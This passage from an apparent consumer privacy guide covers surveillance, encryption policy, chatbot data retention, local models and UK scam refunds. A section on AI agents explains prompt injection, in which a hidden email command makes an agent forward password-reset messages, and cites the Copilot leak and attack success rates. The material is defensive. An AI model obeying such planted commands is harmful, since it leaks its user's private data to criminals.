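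Most people used to be protected because there were too few people to listen to recordings of them, but software can now transcribe, search and summarise those recordings. An analyst can search years of old calls for anyone who mentioned a place or a name, even if they weren't under suspicion. The software may also misinterpret a joke or a dialect, and the person concerned can't correct the summary because they never see it.

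End-to-end encryption helps protect the content of conversations. A phone company, or a state using the company's network, can record an ordinary call and listen to it. If the same two people talk over Signal or WhatsApp, the recording contains only scrambled data, but it still shows that they used the app and often for how long.

### Location

Apps are the easiest source of location data to control, and limiting their permissions also keeps that data from brokers. Google and Apple accounts may also hold a history of places, which users can delete and turn off in the account or phone settings. Photos often contain the coordinates where they were taken. iPhones and Android phones can remove these when sharing a picture, but a recognisable street in the background still reveals the location.

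Someone who fears a partner or former partner should check who can see their location in Find My, Google Maps and family-tracking apps. They should also check their bags and car for small Bluetooth trackers. Phones can now warn of an unknown tracker moving with them, though the warning may take hours. Turning off sharing may alert an abusive partner, so it's safer to plan this with a domestic violence organisation first, using a device the partner has never touched.

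It is much harder to hide your location from the phone company. A phone connects to nearby masts, and the company needs to know which ones to deliver a call. Turning off location services doesn't change this. Some recent iPhones can give certain networks a less precise position, but the company still learns the general area. Airplane mode stops the phone from connecting to masts, and leaving the phone at home works even better. However, a phone that disconnects just before a protest and reconnects just after it can attract attention if somebody is searching for that pattern.

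### VPNs and Tor

A virtual private network, or VPN, sends a device's internet traffic through a company's server, so websites receive the server's address instead of the user's. Tor is a free network that passes traffic through three relays run by volunteers. The first relay has the user's address and the last has the address of the site the user is visiting, but no relay has both.

| Connection | What the internet provider sees | What the website sees | Who can link the user to the site |
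|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Usually the site's name, but not what the user reads there | The user's internet address and approximate city | The provider and the site |
| VPN | That the user has a VPN | The VPN server's address | The VPN company |
| Tor | That the user is on Tor | The last relay's address | Somebody who watches both ends and matches the timing |

Using a VPN means trusting the VPN company instead of the internet provider. That is worthwhile on a hotel's Wi-Fi, or for someone whose provider sells browsing data, but a free VPN with no clear source of income may be worse than the provider. Neither a VPN nor Tor hides users' identity from a service they log in to. A VPN also does not change cookies, browser fingerprints or a phone's satellite position. Tor's own browser prevents much of the fingerprinting by making its users look alike to websites.

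Using Tor can itself also be a clue. In 2013, a Harvard student sent a bomb threat through Tor to avoid an exam, and investigators found him partly because the university's records showed who had connected to Tor on its network shortly before.

### Cloaked photos and patterned shirts

A face recognition system turns each face into a list of numbers and looks for the closest match among the faces it already has. Photo-cloaking tools try to corrupt that collection. *Fawkes* (2020), by Shan, Wenger and colleagues, subtly changes the pixels in people's photos to mislead any model trained on those photos. The tool protected people more than 95% of the time, even against commercial services from Microsoft and Amazon. *LowKey* (2021), by Cherepanova, Goldblum and colleagues, reports reducing the accuracy of both companies' systems to below 1%.

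Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues explain in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2022) why cloaking photos doesn't protect people for long. A posted photo can't be changed after a company has copied it, so the cloak has to fool every future system. The researchers showed that a company can defeat cloaking by training a model on cloaked photos, which it can make with publicly available tools, or by waiting for a better model. Cloaking also doesn't protect old photos, pictures taken by friends, or passport photos.

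Patterned clothing is usually meant to stop software from detecting a person at all. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-shirt!*, printed a shirt that worked in 57% of cases in the physical world, against one particular detector. A camera takes many pictures as somebody walks past, and one clear detection may be enough to identify them. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Segment and Complete*, later trained software to find and erase such patterns before looking for objects. They tested it on flat patches, so its performance on clothing is uncertain. Even so, a shirt designed against a 2020 detector is unlikely to be reliable against an unknown camera in 2026.

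Masks gave better protection at first. In 2020 the US standards agency NIST tested 89 face recognition systems on photos with masks drawn on by software. Even the best systems failed to match 5% to 50% of the masked faces with an unmasked photo of the same person, compared with about 0.3% without masks. Within months, the best new systems failed on 2.4% to 5% of masked faces. These tests used good photos, and recognition is less accurate with distant street cameras, so a mask with a hat and glasses still helps somewhat.

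Covering the face still leaves the rest of the body visible to cameras. MIT Technology Review reported in May 2025 that some US police use software called Track, which follows people through video by their build, clothes, hair and bags. A strikingly patterned shirt would make a person easier to follow. In 2019 London police stopped a man who had covered his face near a face recognition trial, and fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour after he objected.

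People can do more to limit which photos of their face are searchable than to avoid being filmed. Private social media accounts, fewer tagged photos and removal requests to face search sites such as PimEyes make it harder for a stranger with a phone to identify them. These steps don't affect police searches of driving-licence or custody photos.

### Where no personal measure works

Licence-plate readers photograph every passing car and record the time and place. Covering a plate is illegal, and a driver can't opt out. *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide for a Woman Who Got an Abortion* (2025), from the news site 404 Media, describes a search across more than 83,000 cameras, including many in states where abortion is legal. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. No phone setting would have kept her car out of the results. Taking a bus or a lift from a friend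 avoids this one record, but few people can do that every day.

Employers can read what staff write on work accounts and often what they do on work computers, and encryption doesn't help if the employer controls the device. Employees can keep private matters on their own phone and off the office Wi-Fi, but they can't avoid shift records, door passes or recorded meetings. Tax, health and benefits records are even harder to avoid, because people must supply the data to get the service. Requesting a copy of these files may reveal errors, but only the law can limit who searches them and for what purpose.

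### Proposals to scan encrypted messages

End-to-end encryption also depends on governments allowing it. In the EU, the longest dispute concerns a planned regulation against child sexual abuse that its critics call "Chat Control". The European Commission's 2022 proposal included scanning encrypted messages. Meanwhile, temporary rules have let companies voluntarily scan messages that are not end-to-end encrypted. They expired on 3 April 2026, and the EU renewed them in July until April 2028. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026) excludes any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied".

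Negotiators have not settled whether the permanent law will contain the same exclusion. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that they had provisionally left encrypted content out by late November. On 1 December, a leak showed that Ireland, which chairs the talks between member states, had proposed dropping the explicit protection from the rules on voluntary scanning. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that the German lawyers' association warned this could allow client-side scanning, in which software checks messages on the phone before encrypting them. Parliament wants searches aimed at suspects instead. The talks are due to finish on 8 December but may not finish by then.

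The case for scanning is that it protects children who can't protect themselves. According to Parliament's own text, voluntary scanning has helped to identify and rescue victims and to stop images from spreading. Before the rules expired, the Internet Watch Foundation's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026) warned that reports to police would probably fall, as they had during a lapse in 2021. Over 245 children's rights organisations signed a similar letter, published in Child Helpline International's *Joint Statement on the End of EU Legal Basis to Detect CSA* (2026). The 2026 lapse may be a poor test of that prediction because Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat said they would keep scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation*.

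Opponents reply that messages are no longer private between two people if a phone checks them before encrypting them. According to Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to drop indiscriminate scanning (*EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). In an earlier letter, which Breyer quotes in *‘Danger to Democracy’*, more than 500 scientists argued that detectors make too many errors to use on hundreds of millions of people. According to Parliament's text, criminals could also abuse any weakening of encryption, and abused children themselves need confidential ways to reach a trusted adult or a lawyer.

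The objection about errors is weaker for software that matches pictures against a list of known abuse images, because this produces few false alarms. Recognising new images or grooming is much harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people send 100 million pictures a day, that 1 in 100,000 is illegal, and that a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 1 in 1,000 innocent pictures. It would flag 900 illegal pictures and about 100,000 innocent ones a day, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be right. The temporary rules require a person to confirm new material before reporting it, so strangers would look at the innocent pictures.

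In Britain the dispute concerns backups. On 19 November 2026, a tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice requiring it to keep the ability to open iCloud accounts. According to Martin, the government argues that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that online data should be no different. The comparison is fair for a single suspect's account, but Apple can keep that ability only by holding keys to everyone's data, including that of people nobody suspects, and anyone who steals or misuses the keys gets the same access. The government has since narrowed its demand to UK users, and Apple is challenging it (Constantin, 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*). In the first half of 2027, the tribunal plans to hear arguments on whether the notice is lawful.

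Canada's Bill C-22 would widen police access to data held by communication services. It has passed the House of Commons and was before the Senate in October, according to *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part III* (2026) on ABlawg, from the University of Calgary's law faculty. *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part I* (Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt, 2026) argues that Canada needs rules for lawful access and calls the bill long overdue. The government says the bill would not force companies to build "systemic vulnerabilities" into encryption (iClarified, 2026). Signal is unconvinced and has warned that it would leave the country rather than comply, according to Geist's *The Lawful Access Two-Headed Surveillance Monster* (2026). Citizen Lab researcher Kate Robertson is concerned that the bill could force messaging apps to collect metadata, according to the lab's *Signal Warns It Would Pull Out of Canada* (2026).

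For now, users of encrypted apps in the EU don't need to change anything. If an app started scanning messages on the phone, its users probably couldn't turn that off. They could switch to an app that doesn't scan, if one was still available in their country and the people they write to switched too.

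## Using AI assistants without giving away your conversations

A cloud chatbot needs readable text to produce an answer, so the company that runs it can usually read whatever a user types. End-to-end encryption doesn't help, because the company receives the message. Settings can keep conversations out of training and personalised advertising, but a copy normally stays on the company's servers for days or weeks, and staff, police or a court may be able to access it. To avoid leaving that copy, people need either a service that runs its model in sealed hardware that the operator can't look into, or a model that runs on their own device.

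### One prompt from phone to server

Suppose the woman with the knee operation pastes her insurer's refusal letter into ChatGPT and asks how to appeal. In simplified form, this happens:

1. Her phone encrypts the message for the journey, so her internet provider can't read it, and OpenAI's servers decrypt it.
2. The servers may add things ChatGPT remembers about her from earlier chats, then pass everything to the model.
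3. OpenAI stores the conversation in her history and monitors it for fraud and misuse.
4. Depending on her settings, the company may use the chat to train models or show it to human reviewers.
5. If she is on a cheap or free plan, another system may choose an advert to go below the answer.

The table compares the rules for personal accounts in OpenAI's help pages, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*.

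| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, while "Keep activity" is on | Only if the user allows it |
| Normal storage | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | 18 months, which the user can change | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| What can survive deletion | Chats already separated from the account, and data kept for security or legal reasons | Chats that reviewers have read, for up to three years | Training data with identifiers removed, for up to five years, and chats flagged for rule-breaking, for up to two |
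| Temporary chats | No training, copy kept for up to 30 days | No training, copy kept for 72 hours | No training |

An AI model can memorise rare passages from its training data. In 2021 Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues got an early model, GPT-2, to reproduce hundreds of passages word for word, some containing people's names and phone numbers. The chance that a stranger will extract one particular chat this way is probably tiny. The stored copy of the chat, and the people who may read it, are a bigger risk.

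### Human reviewers

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), based on leaked documents, reports that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Part of their job is to make the chatbot less flattering. They sometimes see whole conversations, but not usernames. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they may also see a summary of ChatGPT's memories of the user, which can show what the user has asked about before and roughly where they live.

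OpenAI runs a filter to remove personal details first, but acknowledges that it can miss unusual identifiers. Such a filter will probably catch a phone number but is less likely to catch a description like "the only female vet in our village".

OpenAI says its staff or contractors may read chats to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters or improve its models. Opting out of model improvement removes only the last of these reasons. Google also uses reviewers for safety, even when "Keep activity" is off. Anthropic told reporters that it uses human review on chats from people who have turned the training setting on, after removing account identifiers.

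### Advertising and memory

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that adverts may appear on the Free and Go plans, but not next to conversations about health or politics, so the woman's question about her insurer should attract none. A request for help choosing a mattress, the example in Pogorelec's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026), might attract one. Without personalisation, the system chooses adverts using the current chat and a few basic details such as general location. With personalisation on, it can also use past chats, memories and the adverts a person has clicked.

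OpenAI states that advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views, and cannot influence the answers. If so, this is much milder than the sponsored steering in the bookshop experiment. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) also allows the company to receive information from advertisers about what people have bought.

Meta goes further, and since December 2025 has used conversations with its assistant to choose posts and adverts in most regions. Meta (2025) gives the example of somebody who chats about hiking and may then see adverts for boots. It does not use conversations about health, religion, politics and several other subjects for advertising. Fortune (2025) reported that the only way to opt out was not to use Meta AI. Even that is not a complete opt-out, because Instagram's policy also covers what other people tell the assistant about a user, according to *Instagram begins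 use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025). Google does not currently use Gemini chats to show adverts, and promises to tell users if that changes.

### Courts and police

Deleting a chat doesn't help if a court has ordered the company to keep it. In May 2025, a US judge in the copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. A post on OpenAI's forum, *How Long Does ChatGPT Remember My Data?*, called clearing one's history "purely a cosmetic change" while the order applied. The duty to keep new chats ended that September, but a later order required OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, almost all of them presumably from people with no connection to the dispute.

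Individual people's chats can also be used as evidence in court. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) reports that the Washington Post found at least 12 US cases in two years, both criminal and civil, that used chatbot histories. That is very few for a product with 900 million weekly users, although reporters can't have found them all. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes the newspaper calling chatbots "custodians of a fast-growing trove of intimate data".

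Investigators can also use a prompt to identify the person who typed it. In October 2025, Forbes reported that US federal agents had obtained a warrant for OpenAI's records on whoever had typed prompts that a suspect had described to an undercover officer.

Talking to a chatbot about a legal problem doesn't have the protection of talking to a lawyer. *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* (Arshad, 2026) describes how a New York federal court in February 2026 ordered Bradley Heppner, who faced securities fraud charges, to hand over defence notes written with Claude. The judge reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that its maker's terms do not promise confidentiality. However, a federal court in Michigan protected the ChatGPT material of a plaintiff who had no lawyer that same month. Until higher courts settle the question, people in legal trouble should talk to their lawyer before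 discussing the problem with a chatbot. They should also ask their lawyer before deleting anything, because destroying evidence once a case has begun can be an offence.

### Settings and temporary chats

The first measures take about ten minutes:

1. Turn off training. In ChatGPT, the switch is "Improve the model for everyone" under Settings and then Data Controls, according to instructions from BYU, an American university. In Gemini it is "Keep activity", and in Claude the model improvement setting.
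2. Read what the assistant has remembered, delete anything private, and consider turning memory off.
3. On ChatGPT's free plans, turn off personalised adverts. Free users can also remove adverts altogether in exchange for fewer messages and no image tools.
4. Use a temporary chat for health, money, law and other people's secrets. In ChatGPT, choose "Unpersonalized" before the first message, or the chat can still draw on old memories.
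5. Don't press thumbs up or thumbs down on a private conversation.

If a user rates a response, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic stores a rated conversation for up to five years, and Google may keep the last 24 hours of chats along with the feedback.

These steps work best when taken before a private conversation. Deleting a Gemini chat doesn't remove a copy that a reviewer has already read, and opting out of ChatGPT's training applies only to new conversations. Claude users should check their training setting even if they don't remember choosing one. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced the choice, and existing users saw it in a pop-up with the switch already on.

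Temporary chats aren't fully private either. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* warns that a custom chatbot may pass data from one to an outside company, which can keep it for longer than 30 days, and that saving a temporary chat turns it into an ordinary one.

OpenAI doesn't train its models on conversations from business accounts by default, but the employer's administrators may be able to read them. An employee asking about a grievance or a pregnancy is better off using a personal account on a personal device.

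### Removing identifying details

Removing identifying details from a chat mainly protects people if reviewers read it, it is used for training, or it leaks. This does little against a legal demand, because the chat is still linked to an account with an email address and perhaps a payment card.

The woman could replace her name, policy number, surgeon and hospital with general terms such as "the patient" and "the policy". It would be better to ask, "On what grounds do people appeal when an insurer calls knee surgery medically unnecessary?" without pasting the letter at all. The answer would probably be nearly as useful. If she needs help with the exact wording, she can paste only the disputed paragraph.

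The Hacker News experiment showed that details other than names can identify people, so users should make those details vaguer too. The assistant may still have access to the omitted information through the account's memory.

People can also avoid tying their conversations to an account. DuckDuckGo's free Duck.ai requires no account and passes prompts to several companies' models without the user's IP address. The companies still receive the text, so this hides the user's identity only if the text doesn't reveal it.

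### Sealed hardware

Some services run the model in a confidential computing environment, a part of the server that the processor encrypts and isolates from the operator's staff and software. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles some Apple Intelligence requests this way, WhatsApp uses a similar system for its AI features, and Confer, a chatbot from Signal co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, is built around the idea.

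A promise that nobody can look would be worth no more than a privacy policy, so the user's device checks the server before sending anything. The check is called remote attestation:

1. The chip's maker puts a secret key into each processor and publishes a certificate for it.
2. When the server starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded, the same kind of code that California's deletion platform uses.
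3. The sealed environment creates its own pair of keys. The processor signs a statement containing the hash and the new public key.
4. The user's phone checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate. It also checks that the hash is on a public list of approved software, which outside researchers can inspect.
5. If both checks succeed, the phone encrypts the prompt with the environment's public key. Only that environment can decrypt it.

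The operator can't quietly switch to software that saves prompts, because the hash would change and phones would refuse to connect. If the operator published the new software on the list, researchers could find it. When the software stores nothing, the operator has no old conversations to give to a court.

Users still have to trust several parties. Someone must inspect the published software, the phone app must make the checks, and the chip must protect its secret keys. In October 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors using equipment that cost under $1,000 and was connected to the server's memory. The attack requires physical access to the server, which rules out most criminals but not the server's operator. Apple makes such attacks harder by using its own chips and by sending requests through an outside relay, so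 that an attacker can't easily direct one person's prompts to a compromised server.

Sealed hardware protects a prompt much better than a privacy setting does, but less well than keeping the prompt on your own device. It differs from a chatbot that encrypts only the saved history, such as Proton's Lumo, where the server still handles readable text while it answers. If an iPhone user lets Siri pass a question to an outside chatbot, the chatbot company's rules apply instead of Apple's.

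### Running a model at home

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Free programs such as LM Studio and Ollama fetch the file and open a chat window. The main limit is memory, which is easy to estimate:

*Memory for the weights in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8.*

Developers usually publish model parameters at 16 bits each. Rounding them to 4 bits, called quantisation, slightly reduces accuracy and cuts the size by three quarters. A model with 8 billion parameters then needs 8 × 4 ÷ 8 = 4 GB, and one with 70 billion needs 35 GB. Real files are larger, around 5 GB and 42 GB, because common formats keep some parameters at higher precision.

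The model also needs working memory for the conversation. Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, uses about 128 kilobytes for every token (a piece of text averaging roughly three quarters of a word). A 6,000-word conversation takes about 1 GB, but the longest text the model accepts, nearly 100,000 words, would take about 17 GB, four times as much as the model itself. This model is a tight fit on an 8 GB laptop and runs comfortably on a 16 GB one, except with book-length texts.

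| Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Suitable machine | Rough cost | Reasonable uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 2 GB | Recent phone | Already owned | Rewording, blanking out names |
| 8 billion | 4 GB | Laptop with 16 GB | $600–$1,000 | Drafts, translation, questions about a pasted letter |
| 30 billion | 15 GB | PC with a 24 GB graphics card | $2,000–$3,000 | Harder reasoning, everyday programming |
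| 70 billion | 35 GB | Computer with 64 GB of shared memory | From $2,000 | Longer documents, more general knowledge |
| 120 billion | 60 GB | Computer with 128 GB of shared memory | About $4,000 | The best that most enthusiasts can run |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | Several linked machines | Well over $10,000 | Close to the best cloud models of some months ago |

The prices are approximate, and a shortage of memory chips has pushed many of them up since late 2025. A $2,000 computer would take more than eight years to pay for itself by replacing a $20-a-month cloud subscription, so privacy is the reason to buy one.

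A model's speed depends on how fast the computer can read its memory, since the model reads all its active parameters for each token. A machine that reads 120 GB a second can produce at most 30 tokens a second with a 4 GB model, and about three with a 35 GB model, which is slower than most people read. Many newer models are faster because they use only some of their parameters at a time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses about 5 billion per token, so it answers quickly, though it still needs a lot of memory.

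### How good local models are

The best open-weight models are only some months behind the best cloud models, but they are far too large for a home computer. The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single top gaming card could run smaller models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. If that gap has held, such a card can now match the cloud models of late 2025 or early 2026 on benchmarks. Epoch AI cautioned that developers may tune small models to do well on tests, so the gap in everyday use is probably wider. An ordinary laptop is further behind. A 4 GB model can turn notes into a polite letter, but it can't be expected to finish a day's programming work, as the best cloud systems can.

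Small models are especially weak on facts because they have fewer parameters in which to store them. When OpenAI tested its 2025 models on short factual questions without web access, the open-weight model with about 20 billion parameters answered 7% correctly, the one with about 120 billion answered 17%, and the larger cloud model o3 answered 49%. The smallest usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Newer models have improved, but size still limits their factual knowledge.

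A local model suits tasks where the user supplies the facts, such as summarising a medical letter, sorting bank statements or finding identifying details in a post before publishing it. A cloud model is better for difficult questions that contain nothing personal.

### What stays exposed with a local model

A model that runs at home can still send data out. If it searches the web, the search company receives the query, and "appeal knee surgery refusal" followed by the insurer's name reveals much of what the letter said. Some programs also offer cloud models in the same menu as local ones. Users can check whether a model is local by turning off the Wi-Fi and asking it a question, since a local model will still answer.

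The conversations are usually saved on the computer, where a thief, a partner or the police may find them. Full-disk encryption and a good password help against a thief or a partner, and deleting old chats leaves less for anyone to find.

The model may also carry its maker's bias. Several Chinese models either refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings or give the government's version, and downloading the weights doesn't remove that training. Running the model locally does keep the conversation from going to China, unlike using the same company's app. The user also controls the instructions, so no shop can tell the model to sell its products.

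A local model also doesn't affect anything outside the computer. The pharmacy and the insurer still have their files, the sister's photograph is still online, and a cloned voice on the phone is just as convincing.

### When the assistant can act

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). A user who connects an inbox gives the company far more than prompts, including years of messages from people who never agreed to share them. ChatGPT's memory can draw on connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Anthropic does not train Claude on raw content from connected services, but this exclusion does not cover anything the user copies into the chat.

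Agents also create a new way to steal from people. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the text it is working on in the same form, so it can follow commands in that text as if its owner had given them. In an attack called prompt injection, a criminal hides a command in an email or web page, such as one to find the latest password-reset message and forward it. The victim doesn't have to click on anything or be deceived. In June 2025, security researchers revealed that a single email could have made Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak its user's data in this way. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and knew of no customers who had been harmed.

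Developers have made such attacks much harder. In Anthropic's early tests of a browser agent, 23.6% of attacks succeeded without special defences and 11.2% with them. By November 2025, a newer model had cut the rate to about 1%. That is still a risk for an agent that reads everything. If each malicious message had an independent 1% chance of success, an agent that met 100 of them in a year would have about a 63% chance of following at least one.

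The programmer Simon Willison points out that this kind of theft needs three things at once: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. An agent that lacks any one of them can't leak secrets to a stranger, even if it follows a hidden command. An agent that reads the inbox should therefore not be able to send messages or open web pages by itself, and an agent that browses freely should not have access to the inbox. The precautions below follow from this reasoning, but no trial has measured how many losses they prevent.

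| Permission | What to allow | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Reading a separate address for bookings and receipts, and writing drafts | The main inbox, which receives password resets, and sending without approval |
| Payments | A virtual or prepaid card with a low limit | Bank logins, savings, stored cards and transfers to new payees |
| Browser | A separate profile that isn't logged in to anything important | Saved passwords, and sessions for the bank or main email account |
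| Files | One folder for the task | The whole drive, identity documents and medical letters |
| Contacts and messages | Single names when the task needs them | The full address book and private chats |
| Outside connectors | Those from companies the user already trusts | Custom ones that nobody has checked |

Google warns that Gemini can make purchases or share data unexpectedly, and that unchecked third-party connections may expose passwords and accounts. It advises users to supervise tasks closely and interrupt them if necessary. Few people will watch an agent for an hour, because they use one so they can do something else. Requiring approval for every payment and outgoing message is more realistic, but people who approve 20 harmless requests a day may stop reading them. It helps to reserve approvals for actions that are hard to undo, and to check the payee and amount in the bank's or shop's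 own app, because a hijacked agent could describe the payment falsely.

People who already use an agent should review its connected accounts and remove any it no longer needs. Disconnecting an account stops new access, but information from it may remain in old chats and memories, which the user has to delete separately.

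## What banks, platforms and laws do

Most of the measures so far depend on people remembering a code word, changing a setting or sending a request. Banks, phone companies and legislators can protect people by default, which brings uptake close to 1 in the formula for harm avoided. It is less clear how much harm these protections prevent, because only one has been thoroughly evaluated, Britain's requirement that banks refund most victims of payment scams. Losses on the payments it covers have fallen by about a fifth, probably in part because of the rule. Evidence on the rules against manipulation and profiling is much thinner.

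| Protection | Where, and since when | Measured effect on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds for scam payments | UK, October 2024 | Losses about 21% lower, cause partly uncertain |
| Refunds when a scammer poses as the bank | EU, probably late 2028 | None yet |
| Name checks on bank transfers | UK, 2020; euro area, October 2025 | Hard to separate from other measures |
| Caller authentication | US, 2021 | Complaints about unwanted calls halved by 2024, cause unclear |
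| Ban on harmful AI manipulation | EU, February 2025 | None yet |
| Duty to label chatbots as AI | EU, August 2026 | None yet, and no effect on persuasion in an experiment |
| Safety rules for companion chatbots | New York, November 2025; California, January 2026 | None yet |

### How the British refund works

In an authorised payment scam, the criminal deceives the victim into making the payment personally. The British name is authorised push payment fraud, or APP fraud. Until 2024 most large British banks followed a voluntary refund code, whose members returned 68% of the money their customers lost in 2023. Other firms mostly returned 17%. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, describes the compulsory rule that replaced the code in October 2024:

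1. The victim reports the scam to their own bank within 13 months.
2. The bank checks the claim. It can refuse if the customer took too little care, for example by ignoring a specific warning or by not answering its questions.
3. The bank normally pays within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim. It may keep back up to £100.
4. The bank that received the money pays half of the refund.

Banks can't apply the care test or the £100 deduction to vulnerable customers whose circumstances made it harder to protect themselves.

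The fourth step was the biggest change. A scammer needs an account to receive the money, often one belonging to a "mule", someone who passes stolen money on. Banks that held such accounts generally used to pay victims nothing, so they had little financial reason to look for these accounts.

| What the victim does | What the bank must refund |
|---|---|
| Sends £2,000 to a "grandson's" new UK account | £1,900 to £2,000 |
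| Sends £120,000 to a fake investment firm's UK account | No more than £85,000 |
| Sends £20,000 to their own account at a crypto exchange, and from there to a scammer | Normally nothing |
| Sends £5,000 to an account abroad | Nothing |

### Whether it reduced fraud

Frontier Economics collected data from 23 payment firms that handle 95% of the market, and interviewed 25 firms and other organisations. It dated each scam by when the victim paid, and counted only those reported within six months, because many scams from 2025 had not yet been reported. It then compared April to December 2023, before the regulator published the final rules, with the rules' first year, and adjusted for the usual summer peak.

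Losses were about 21% lower after the refund rule took effect, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million of transfers fell further, from £181 to £116. A drop this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison can't show how much of it the rule caused. The rule applied to every firm at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and smaller banks were also extending their name checks. In Australia, which had no refund rule, reported scam losses fell by about a quarter in 2024. The Australian figures cover more kinds of scam, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that losses can fall a long way for other reasons.

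The best evidence that the rule contributed is the difference between firms. The five with the highest rates of incoming scam money before the rule, which stood to lose the most from it, cut those rates by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some did not cut them at all. However, firms with an unusually bad year tend to look more ordinary in the next one regardless of the law, a weakness in this evidence that the evaluation doesn't discuss at length. Interviews also suggest that the rule contributed. One firm outside the old code called it "the main driver behind the investment" in a programme that included new detection models and a system for holding risky payments. That firm's losses were about half what it had forecast. Firms that already refunded their customers were more likely to say that the rule had sped up existing plans.

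The rule probably caused part of the fall, but the data can't show whether it caused a third or nearly all of it. The rule may also have done more than the 21% suggests, because scams might have increased without it as criminals got better AI tools.

Newer figures seem to point the other way. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that authorised scam losses in the first half of 2026 were £316 million, 22% more than a year earlier. The figures come from the banks' trade body, UK Finance, which counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, not when the victim pays. Frontier Economics used this delay to explain why UK Finance had also reported a rise for 2025, since victims of investment fraud can take 18 months to realise they were defrauded. That explanation works less well for 2026, when many of the late claims would be about payments made after the rule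 began. UK Finance also counts payments that the rule doesn't cover, such as those sent abroad. It won't be clear whether the early fall lasted until somebody counts the scams of 2026 by date of payment.

### Costs and displaced fraud

Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims handling and reporting. Subtracting this from the £73 million leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Total refunds hardly changed, because banks refunded a larger share of a smaller loss.

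That sum leaves out two large uncertain items. Victims had not yet reported some of the slower scams, and if those fell at the same rate, the benefit grows by £18 million. But annual losses on scam payments sent abroad rose from £21 million to £60 million between 2023 and 2025. If criminals moved there because of the rule, the cost grows by £39 million, and the net result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. On these numbers the rule roughly breaks even, before counting the distress that the prevented scams would have caused. Frontier Economics still thinks the benefits are probably larger than the costs, and estimates that there are about 34,800 fewer cases a year.

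The rule also covers only one route for payment fraud, so even a solid reduction of £73 million is less than 6% of the £1.3 billion that Britain lost to payment fraud of all kinds in 2025.

### Do refunds make people careless?

Frontier Economics found no evidence that customers who expect a refund stop being careful, as banks and others had warned they would. Banks rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer had taken too little care. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports the same share of claims over the first 18 months, and the rate in the last two quarters was the lowest so far. Banks also rejected 0.5% of claims by value because the "victim" had invented the scam.

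The rejection rate is a poor measure of carelessness, though, because it reflects what banks can prove. Banks told the evaluators that they find the care test hard to apply even when they think a customer was reckless, and a few suspect that false claims have risen. The number of scam payments did rise again in spring and summer 2025, mostly in small purchase scams, where people might be expected to relax first. That rise may also reflect criminals asking for several small payments instead of one large one.

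A better reason to doubt that refunds make people careless is that few people knew about them. In a January 2025 survey, 24% of consumers were aware of the rule, and people can't become careless because of a refund they have never heard of. This also means the claim hasn't been properly tested. If awareness grew to 80%, people might take less care, although the £100 deduction, the care test and the distress of being defrauded would still give them reasons to be careful.

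### Who gets less than a full refund

Banks now return 65% of all the money that victims report losing, up from 54% before the rule. Other official figures are higher because they leave out claims that fall outside the rule. For claims within it, the Payment Systems Regulator reports a refund rate of 97%, while its dashboard shows 88% of the money refunded. The dashboard's total includes sums above the £85,000 limit and below the £100 deduction, which may explain some of the gap. Banks judged that about three in ten of the 438,300 claims in the first 18 months did not qualify.

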